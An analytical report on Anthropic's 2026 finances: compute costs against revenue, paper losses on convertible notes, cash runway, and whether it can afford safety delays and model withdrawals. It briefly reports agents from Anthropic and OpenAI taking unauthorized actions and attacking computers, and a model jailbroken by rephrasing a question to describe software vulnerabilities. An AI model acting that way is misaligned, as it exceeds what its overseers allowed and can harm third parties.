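Compared across the first half of each year, Anthropic's compute costs fell from about twice its revenue to 55% of it. They then rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 to 58% in the third. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, traced both quarterly figures to Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November. Revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to $1.72 in the third, when revenue was $16.956 billion and compute costs were $9.863 billion.

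Revenue per extra dollar of compute fell more sharply than the averages show. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, Anthropic's quarterly compute bill rose by about $2.2 billion and its revenue by $6.8 billion, or about $3.20 of extra revenue for each extra dollar of compute. Between the second and third quarters, the bill rose by $4.3 billion and revenue by $5.4 billion, or about $1.25 per extra dollar. Adding back the roughly $600 million Anthropic lost to price cuts and discounts would raise this to about $1.40. The extra machines did not necessarily cause the extra revenue, because some went to research and some were expensive short-term rentals. But if expansion kept bringing in $1.25 per dollar, Anthropic would lose money on it after paying its other costs.

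In the report Dina relayed, TechCrunch thought the weaker margin was probably temporary, because Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity as its dedicated sites open. It is plausible that each machine will cost less, but the margin also depends on how many machines Anthropic takes on and whether customers use them.

### How much goes to research

Press accounts of how Anthropic divides its compute are inconsistent. Kahn reported that in the first half of 2026 the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and another $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, a total of $12.1 billion. But according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026), Anthropic's entire compute and infrastructure bill for those six months was $8.945 billion.

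The $2.4 billion is probably right, because it is about 15% of revenue and so matches the 85% gross margin in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. The $9.7 billion is more likely the whole research and development budget, including researchers' pay. If all of the $2.4 billion was compute, about $6.5 billion remained for everything else, mostly research. The true research figure could be lower if Anthropic records the cost of serving free users separately, or higher if the $2.4 billion includes costs such as customer support.

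On this estimate, about 27% of Anthropic's compute served paying customers, and each dollar spent on that compute brought in about $6.80. In the sketch Amodei gave Patel, half the compute served customers and earned $3 per dollar. By the estimate, Anthropic spends a larger share on research than in the sketch and earns more than twice as much per dollar on the rest.

A year earlier, serving customers had cost about $1.0 billion, or 88 cents of every dollar of revenue. Research and other compute had cost about $1.3 billion, slightly more than total revenue. By the first half of 2026, serving costs had little more than doubled, research compute had grown about fivefold, and revenue had grown fourteenfold. Compute costs fell relative to revenue because customers paid much more for each dollar of serving capacity, not because Anthropic cut research. Perhaps the models ran more efficiently, machines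 sat idle less, or buyers moved to more expensive models.

If Anthropic's gross margin stayed above 80% during the third-quarter shortage, serving customers cost at most $3.4 billion that quarter, while it spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute. It could have served every paying customer without the short-term machines by taking enough chips from its researchers. It rented them instead, so much of the premium it paid in effect went toward keeping research going.

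### Why the $80.7 billion loss cost almost no cash

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, about five times its revenue. Parekh's breakdown of the S-1 shows that little of the loss came from running the company.

| Part of the first-half loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Operating loss | $0.7 billion |
| Rise in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments | $72.4 billion |
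| Fair-value charges on agreements to sell further notes | $8.8 billion |

The parts add up to a little over $1 billion more than the total, probably because Anthropic earned interest on its cash.

Suppose a lender holds a $1 million note that it can convert into shares at $3.37 each, as with Amazon's older notes. The note converts into about 297,000 shares. If the share price rises from $40 to $80, the note's value rises from $11.9 million to $23.7 million. The company that issued the note records the $11.9 million increase as a loss, although it has paid nothing.

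The loss falls on existing shareholders, who own a smaller part of the company when the note converts and the lender gets shares for $3.37 that other investors are buying for $80. It doesn't reduce the cash available to pay data centre owners. Mowshowitz dismissed the loss partly because the notes had in effect already become shares.

Rubio-Licht attributed Anthropic's third-quarter net loss of $23.3 billion largely to computing costs. But those costs count towards the operating result, which was a loss of only $567 million, and Nolan correctly traced most of the rest to convertible notes. By the end of September Anthropic had an accumulated deficit of $156.2 billion, of which $135.1 billion came from revaluing those notes, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic现金及短期投资合计1319亿美元 前三季度经营现金流转正* (2026).

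The accounting can also make the company's results look better than they are. Amazon's remaining notes were worth about $128 billion at the offer price. If Anthropic keeps valuing them the same way and its shares fall by 10%, it will record a paper gain of nearly $13 billion in a quarter when investors have become more worried about it. Net income is therefore a poor guide to whether Anthropic can pay its bills.

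Cash flow is a better measure than reported profit. Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, after using $1.5 billion in the same months of 2025. The total for the year reached $6.6 billion by the end of September, so the third quarter added $2.7 billion despite an operating loss. Charges for donations and stock-based pay reduce reported profit but use no cash at the time.

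东方财富网 reported that Anthropic held $95.6 billion in cash and equivalents and $36.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 September, with another $14.8 billion available from its credit line. Cash and investments totalled $131.9 billion, only $0.2 billion more than in June. Most of the third quarter's $2.7 billion must have gone to things outside daily operations, such as equipment.

Nearly all of this money came from investors, who put in $110.8 billion in the first half of 2026. In November Anthropic received about $118 billion more from its share sales, before fees, bringing the total to about $250 billion, excluding the credit line.

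### What customers have promised

Anthropic can predict its bills much better than its income. Kahn reported that about $13.1 billion of its first-half revenue, or 80%, came from businesses that pay for what they use. Many contracts let customers use less, or leave, with little or no notice. The other 20% is not much more predictable if most of it comes from subscribers who can cancel at the end of the month.

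Companies report revenue that customers have already contracted for as remaining performance obligations. EconoTimes explained that this measure combines customers' advance payments with amounts due under contracts they cannot cancel. Anthropic's total was $10.8 billion in June 2026, less than it earned in the second quarter. Even if all of that came in during the year to September 2027, it would cover only about 15% of the payments Anthropic has due.

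To narrow the gap, Anthropic has been offering large customers cheaper tokens if they sign non-cancelable, multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum spend. Suppose a customer expects to spend $10 million a year at the standard price, and Anthropic offers 15% off in return for a minimum of $8.5 million a year. Anthropic gives up $1.5 million a year if the customer's plans hold, but still collects $8.5 million a year if the customer leaves. The discount is worth giving if Anthropic would otherwise expect to lose more than 15% of that customer's spending. A company with large fixed bills might give a discount larger than its expected loss to avoid a bad year.

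But customers want long contracts most when they fear a shortage or higher prices. With competitors cutting prices, businesses have less reason to commit, so Anthropic may have to offer bigger discounts when it most needs guaranteed revenue. To cover half of the $70.7 billion in bills with fixed minimums, Anthropic would also need more than three times as much contracted revenue as it had in June, all payable within the year.

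Anthropic has some protection because its revenue is spread across many customers, and it could lose any one of them without serious trouble. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 in twelve months, and about 250 had spent more than $10 million, according to Rijo. The five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none accounted for more than 10%, according to The Culled Criterion's *Can AI Revenue Growth Pay for a $637 Billion Compute Tab?*, an article written with the help of AI.

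The danger is that many customers could cut back at the same time. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. They may not yet know how much of that spending is worthwhile, and a finance department looking for savings would notice the new bill first. If each customer cut its use of Claude by a third, Anthropic could lose a third of its revenue without losing any customers.

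The Culled Criterion also reported that about 48% of first-half revenue came through cloud marketplaces, where businesses buy Claude from companies such as Amazon and Google. These companies also sell competing models to the same buyers, so a customer could switch models without changing its cloud provider. Anthropic might also turn away some revenue, because in recent periods 5% to 7% came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies.

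### The next four quarters

The simplest way to compare revenue with the payments due is to start from the third quarter's $17.0 billion and assume a constant growth rate for the four quarters to September 2027. If revenue grows by a rate g each quarter, the four quarters add up to

$17.0 billion × [(1 + g) + (1 + g)² + (1 + g)³ + (1 + g)⁴].

Revenue also has to cover salaries, marketing and commissions. Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter. Subtracting $9.9 billion of compute, $2.0 billion of donation charges and $1.1 billion of stock-based pay leaves about $4.6 billion, or 27% of revenue. The last column of the table assumes that these other costs stay at that share.

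| Growth per quarter | Revenue over four quarters | $70.7 billion as a share of revenue | Left after compute payments | Left after other costs too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $68 billion | 104% | −$3 billion | −$21 billion |
| 10% | $87 billion | 81% | $16 billion | −$7 billion |
| 15% | $98 billion | 72% | $27 billion | About zero |
| 20% | $110 billion | 65% | $39 billion | $9 billion |
| 25% | $123 billion | 58% | $52 billion | $19 billion |

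$70.7 billion is 79% more than four times the third quarter's compute bill. To keep compute near 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need revenue to exceed four times its third-quarter level by the same percentage, which means growing by about 25% a quarter. To cover its costs without drawing on its savings, it would need to grow by about 15% a quarter. Even that is about 75% over a full year, which few companies of its size have ever managed.

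Quarterly growth of 25% is modest for Anthropic. Its revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, which Mowshowitz considered a poor quarter. In October he expected growth to pick up again in the fourth. Anthropic could also meet the target even if growth slowed considerably. If quarterly growth fell to 35%, then 26%, 20% and 15%, revenue for the four quarters would total about $126 billion.

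But the growth rate fell by two thirds between the second and third quarters. If it kept falling by two thirds each quarter, revenue would total about $82 billion, roughly what steady growth of 7% or 8% a quarter would produce. Anthropic told investors to expect its growth rate "to decline over time and to fluctuate from period to period", but didn't give them a forecast.

Anthropic's compute bills also rise unevenly. It expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month from December, or $9.3 billion a quarter, compared with roughly $5.0 billion in the third quarter if SpaceX's Customer B was Anthropic. If the rest of its compute bill stayed the same, the total would reach about $14 billion in the first quarter of 2027. Keeping that at 58% of revenue would require about $24 billion of revenue, or growth of 20% in each of the next two quarters. Other new capacity, such as that from the Microsoft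 contract that began in November, would raise the target. The results for early 2027 will therefore be the first real test of whether revenue can keep up, and they will come before Anthropic can leave either SpaceX contract.

The comparison also mixes two kinds of figure. The 58% comes from accounting costs, which a company records as it uses a service, while the $70.7 billion counts payments when they fall due. A company may pay a deposit on a data centre long before it opens, or record a lease with rising rent at the same average cost every year. The $70.7 billion leaves out computing power Anthropic has yet to order, such as further short-term rentals. To keep the ratio at 58%, revenue would have to grow 17% or 18% a quarter if the accounting cost came to $60 billion, and about 30% a quarter if it came to $80 billion.

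### How long the money would last

Even with no growth, Anthropic could afford the year to September 2027, which would use about $21 billion of its $250 billion.

The following years are harder, because the payments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. Anthropic would need revenue of about $160 billion a year to cover them from sales if its other costs stayed at 27% of revenue. Growing 25% a quarter for four quarters would bring it to an annual rate of $166 billion by September 2027. At 15% a quarter, it would reach $119 billion and would have to keep growing or draw on its savings.

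If revenue never rose above the third quarter's level, Anthropic would take in about $289 billion by the end of 2030 and have $211 billion left after its other costs. With its $250 billion of savings, it would have about $461 billion to cover $451.6 billion of payments due. Anthropic could therefore stop growing in September 2026 and still pay its existing contracts until the end of 2030, though it would have almost nothing left. That is a stronger position than the sceptics argue, and much of it is due to the $118 billion share sale in November. Without that sale, the money would run out around the middle of 2029.

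A fall in revenue would be much more dangerous. Anthropic would still be renting computers for the customers it had expected. If revenue halved at once and the company could not reduce its other costs, the $250 billion would last until the second half of 2029.

The money could last longer if Anthropic ended its deal with SpaceX or paid part of Broadcom's rent with notes, or if some suppliers never delivered. Anthropic would also earn interest on its savings, which at 4% on $250 billion would be $10 billion in the first year. But the calculation is too optimistic in assuming that Anthropic will sign no new contracts for four years and keep all its customers while its competitors buy more compute. It also leaves out the data centre equipment Anthropic buys for itself and any debts it has to repay in cash.

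## Whether Anthropic can slow down and still pay for its computers

Anthropic could survive a slow year on its savings, but it has told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its compute commitments, in a passage of its S-1 that Kahn quoted. Yet on 19 November, before ringing the Nasdaq's opening bell, Amodei promised to pace the training and release of AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe and will stay under human control, NPR reported. Critics see a conflict between the two statements. Anthropic has to pay its bills on fixed dates, but nobody knows how long the safety work will take.

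### What Anthropic has promised

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for the AI industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside every leading AI company with the same access as employees. He also wanted companies in democracies to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and governments to seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

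The S-1 kept that limit in October. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic would accept evaluators on its own but do the rest only if its competitors did too. Amodei's Nasdaq statement had no such condition. According to Huamani, Amodei told CNBC the same day that AI companies used to drive at 60 miles an hour and could now drive at 200. He said Anthropic had in effect chosen 90 and would use the "surplus" to build the model properly. Ninety is still faster than before, and METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled in a year would put it closer to 120.

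On 30 November Anthropic went further than the S-1 had suggested and postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would wait longer if its safety work was not ready, ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The main purposes were to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what people intend, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable.

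In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described these steps as voluntary and unilateral, and wrote that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that the company sometimes makes such sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

Anthropic has weakened a promise of this kind before. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules, used to include a pledge to halt work on new models if they outpaced its safety measures. The company weakened that pledge in February 2026, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that what remained were "no commitments, only statements of intent". The six-week delay is a modest test, but it is therefore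 better evidence of what Anthropic will do than anything Amodei said at the Nasdaq.

### Slower training

A pause in training costs Anthropic no revenue at first, because customers pay for models it has already finished. After disclosing three incidents in July in which its agents took unauthorized actions, the company stopped using higher-risk reinforcement-learning exercises on unreleased models for several weeks. It had resumed most of this training by September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI also paused some work. Fortune (2026) quoted a commentator known as Roon, who hoped that next time the companies would slow down before anything went wrong. The November delay was that kind of slowdown, since Amodei said no security incident had prompted it.

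Postponing one pretraining run also frees few computers. A run of 10²⁶ calculations would cost about 2% of Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter. Even if the company postponed a run several times larger, most of its computers would still be busy, and it would owe the same rent for all of them.

The cost comes later, when the new model reaches customers six weeks late. Suppose, as a harsh case, that all of Anthropic's growth depends on new models and that the delay pushes every future sale back by six weeks. If revenue would otherwise grow by a rate g each quarter, each quarter's revenue falls by the fraction

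1 − (1 + g)^(−6/13),

because a quarter has 13 weeks. The table applies this to the year to September 2027, with $70.7 billion of purchase and lease payments and with salaries and other costs at the level Anthropic would have planned.

| Growth per quarter | Revenue lost to a six-week delay | Left after all costs, without the delay | Left after all costs, with the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $6 billion | About zero | −$6 billion |
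| 20% | $9 billion | $9 billion | About zero |
| 25% | $12 billion | $19 billion | $7 billion |

The actual loss that year should be less than $12 billion. A model that starts training in January instead of November would not have earned anything for months either way, and customers keep finding new uses for the models they already have. Even a $12 billion loss would be about 5% of Anthropic's cash and investments, so the company can afford this delay and several more like it.

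Amodei wrote that a six-week delay is "very substantial" competitively, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If OpenAI released a better model during those weeks and some of Anthropic's customers moved to it, Anthropic would lose more than six weeks of growth, because it would have to win those customers back.

### Holding back a finished model

Delaying a release is more expensive than delaying training, because Anthropic has by then paid for the research, the training and the capacity reserved to serve the new model, but earns nothing from it until launch. Lotz reported that Amodei listed paused launches among the company's voluntary safety practices.

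A model also loses value while its release is delayed. If Rolfes is right that a model's lead on standard tests halves every six to twelve months, a three-month delay would use up 16% to 29% of that lead before any customer paid for the model. Anthropic might then have to charge less, and it would have fewer months of sales before a competitor caught up.

During a delay, Anthropic can use its reserved machines to run older models, if customers want more of those, or give the machines to its researchers. It can also use the unreleased model internally, which is valuable because so much of its research now depends on Claude. That would recover some of the cost, but it could defeat the purpose of the delay by speeding up development of the next model. The new 14-day wait limits this only briefly, since a company that held a model back for three months could still use it for about eleven weeks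 of capability research.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

Taking a model off the market loses revenue from existing customers. Anthropic had to withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them. Roytburg (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the order. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare (2026).

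Press reports traced the order to Amazon. Its researchers had reportedly got Fable to describe software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and had then taken the result to the White House. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said other companies' models could find them too.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the lost revenue, but it can be roughly estimated. Anthropic was taking in about $150 million a day in late June, a figure between its daily averages for the second and third quarters, which comes to about $2.9 billion over the 19 days. If the two models accounted for a fifth of sales, and half of those sales were lost while the other half moved to older Claude models, Anthropic lost about $285 million, or roughly 2.5% of second-quarter revenue. The fifth and the half are guesses. Both models were new, so few businesses can have rebuilt their software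 around them.

The quarterly results are consistent with a small loss from the withdrawal. Nearly all of the withdrawal fell in the second quarter, when revenue more than doubled. The withdrawal is also a poor explanation for the slowdown that followed, because losing sales in June would have made the third quarter's growth look faster by comparison, unless customers left for good. Mowshowitz's explanations for the slowdown did not include the withdrawal. He mentioned unpopular models, a strong competitor, concerns about how Fable retains customers' data, and claims that AI use dips in summer.

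David Linthicum, a cloud analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, expected the damage to come from foreign customers, who might turn to developers in their own countries. He also expected Anthropic and the government to reconcile within 48 hours, which proved far too optimistic. Customers will tolerate a 19-day withdrawal more readily than a six-month one, so the June case is little evidence of what a long withdrawal would do.

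A safety withdrawal could also be much wider. Suppose that, for the whole third quarter, Anthropic had withdrawn models that brought in half its revenue, and half of the affected customers had switched to older Claude models. Revenue would have fallen by a quarter, to $12.7 billion. After $9.9 billion of compute and about $4.6 billion of other costs, the company would have been $1.7 billion short, which it could easily have paid from savings. But if the fault lay in how Anthropic trains all its models, customers would have no older Claude to switch to, and Anthropic would lose billions of dollars a month because it would still owe its suppliers the same amount.

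### Pressure from shareholders

Critics disagree about which way Amodei will err. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei can't always have his way*, worried that he would be too stubborn. Olson noted that computing costs had just grown faster than revenue for the first time, and asked what would happen when his principles clashed with public investors' demands. The day before trading began, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, made nearly the opposite complaint. It called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and said the company warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the promise that Anthropic had weakened in February, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

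Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to Amodei's role even if his concern is sincere. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it proposed the rules for slowing down, and Karpf doubted that the industry should police itself. The computing contracts strengthen his argument because they give Amodei, however honest he is, a financial reason worth hundreds of billions of dollars to conclude that a model is safe enough to sell.

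Anthropic replies that its structure protects it from shareholders. Because it is a public benefit corporation, its directors can justify an expensive delay without showing that it will pay off. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose four of the seven directors, NPR reported, and the founders in effect choose the other three. The founders also hold 50.1% of the general vote, so if they stay united, outside investors cannot outvote them.

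These protections are strong against a hostile shareholder but weaker against the founders' own interests. All seven founders, acting with a majority of voting shareholders, can dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could therefore unite against the trust in a dispute over whether to hold a model back. Each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion after the first day of trading, and the 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to philanthropy, but the pledge is voluntary. Huamani also noted that few public benefit corporations have listed their shares, and those that have are far smaller, so there is little experience of how such a company behaves when safety becomes expensive.

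Tallarita also predicted that the share price would react to safety decisions that hurt profits, and that investors would then press the company to change course. On the day Anthropic announced the six-week delay, its shares rose 15.9% to $106.45, about 28% above the offer price. Investors did not punish the company for this delay, but ABC News gave no cause for the rise, and one day's trading cannot show that investors approve of slowing down.

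### What would pay the bills

Anthropic's legal status and its founders' votes don't reduce what it owes. Google and Amazon can demand their minimum payments whatever Anthropic's directors think about the public interest. The founders can outvote existing shareholders, but they can't make anyone buy new shares or bonds. From late 2027, when payments average $117 billion a year, Anthropic would need much higher revenue or more outside money. A slowdown could also hold up money that investors have promised, since Google may delay its remaining financing if Anthropic misses revenue targets.

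Amodei's plan to spend the "surplus" on safety is a sensible use of machines that Anthropic has to pay for anyway. Kaplan considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which suggests that safety researchers would benefit from it too. But their work brings in no direct revenue to help pay for the machines.

When customers are waiting for capacity, giving them the freed machines is a better option. If Anthropic had cut its research compute by about 75% in the third quarter, it could have done without its short-term rentals and made an operating profit of more than $4 billion. Slowing research can therefore raise profit for a while, but not if customers already have all the Claude they want, and it lowers profit once competitors' models are clearly better.

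If Anthropic gave up the SpaceX machines in spring 2027, its computing bill would stop growing but probably wouldn't fall below $70.7 billion for the year, because that figure already seems to exclude the months Anthropic can cancel.

The money from the share sale is Anthropic's best answer to its fixed computer bills. Amodei said at the Nasdaq that a stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing". The sale does put pressure on Anthropic, as critics say, but it also gave the company the means to resist. Since its savings would easily cover a year without growth, Anthropic can't plausibly blame its computer bills if it rushes a model out in 2027. By 2029 or 2030, after several years of heavy payments, the bills could be a real reason for rushing.

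Amodei would prefer that all developers slow down together, which he wrote would give them time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A joint slowdown would remove much of the danger of Anthropic losing customers to OpenAI or Google, although Chinese developers, which he says are usually six to twelve months behind, could catch up. He acknowledged that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Even if everyone slowed down, Anthropic would keep its place in the market, but the market might grow too slowly for it to pay for its computing contracts. Anthropic can reportedly cancel its deals with Google and Amazon only if the supplier commits a serious breach, so a law that slowed the whole industry might not release it from them. However, its suppliers would have more reason to renegotiate if several of their largest customers were in the same position.
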